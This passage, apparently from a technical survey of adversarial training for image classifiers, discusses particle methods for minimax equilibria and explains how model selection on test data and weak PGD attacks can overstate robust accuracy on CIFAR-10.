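$$\mathbf{x}'\leftarrow\mathbf{x}'+\tau\,\nabla U(\mathbf{x}'),\qquad \omega\leftarrow\frac{\omega\,e^{\tau\kappa U(\mathbf{x}')}}{Z}.$$

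The constant $\kappa$ sets the speed of reweighting, and $Z$ keeps the total mass of each original input unchanged. The learner's particles follow the same rule with the signs reversed, so they move downhill on the loss and lose mass if they raise it.

In this example, each of the learner's particles is one hidden unit, and together they form a single wide network with one hidden layer. The network's score is an average over its units, so it is linear in the distribution of units. With a convex loss, the payoff is therefore convex for the learner, even without a random choice between classifiers. The method can also treat each particle as a complete classifier, as in the mixtures above.

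García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, over any fixed period, large numbers of particles behave almost like continuous clouds that follow a pair of differential equations. They also prove that the time averages of the two clouds become an approximate equilibrium, to any chosen accuracy, if both clouds start spread over all possible positions and the accumulated step size is small enough. As with FRAT, this condition means the particles hardly move, and the theorem relies on reweighting.

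The requirement on the attack's starting position is unnecessary if the penalty for moving inputs is large enough. The penalty then outweighs the curvature of the loss, so gradient ascent finds the best attack from any start. In this version, the learner has to update much more slowly than the adversary, which in practice means several attack updates per network update. This brings back the inner loop of standard adversarial training, except that the attack no longer starts afresh each time.

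The results require a bounded payoff that varies smoothly. This excludes a hard limit $\varepsilon$, where the penalty would jump to infinity, and the common activation function $\max(t,0)$, whose slope jumps at zero. The particle methods are therefore less closely related to the $W_\infty$ game than their shared motivation suggests.

Two related methods, one by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues and one by Wang and Chizat, come from work on general zero-sum games. According to García Trillos and García Trillos, both assume a payoff that is linear in each player's distribution. Wang and Chizat prove the stronger result that their particles converge exponentially fast to an exact equilibrium, but they assume that this equilibrium is unique and uses finitely many points. Neither method keeps one side of the attack fixed to the training data, as adversarial training must. According to Xie and colleagues,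 the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also cannot handle an adversary confined to a ball.

### From the theorem to a trained network

The minimax theorem applies to two-class problems in which the learner may choose any Borel function. The image experiments use ten or a hundred classes and networks with a fixed architecture, so the order of play can matter there. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best weights.

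Training uses a finite sample in place of the class distributions, and a network can become robust on the sample without becoming robust on new data. For mixtures of one to four networks, Meunier and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaked about halfway through training and then declined. They kept the version that did best on the test images under a 20-step attack. Selecting a model on the same images used to report its accuracy tends to overstate that accuracy.

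PGD finds only approximate best responses, which affects both training and testing. BAT, for example, uses cross-entropy to generate its training attacks. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack on cross-entropy, at 53.3%. Against an attack that used differences between the class scores, its accuracy fell to 45.2%, below the 48.1% of standard training.

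A weak attack can also lead to the wrong choice of model. For a mixture of five networks, the version from epoch 198, near the end of training, did best against the 20-step attack used by Meunier and colleagues. Against a stronger 100-step attack, its accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 47.6% for the version from epoch 101.
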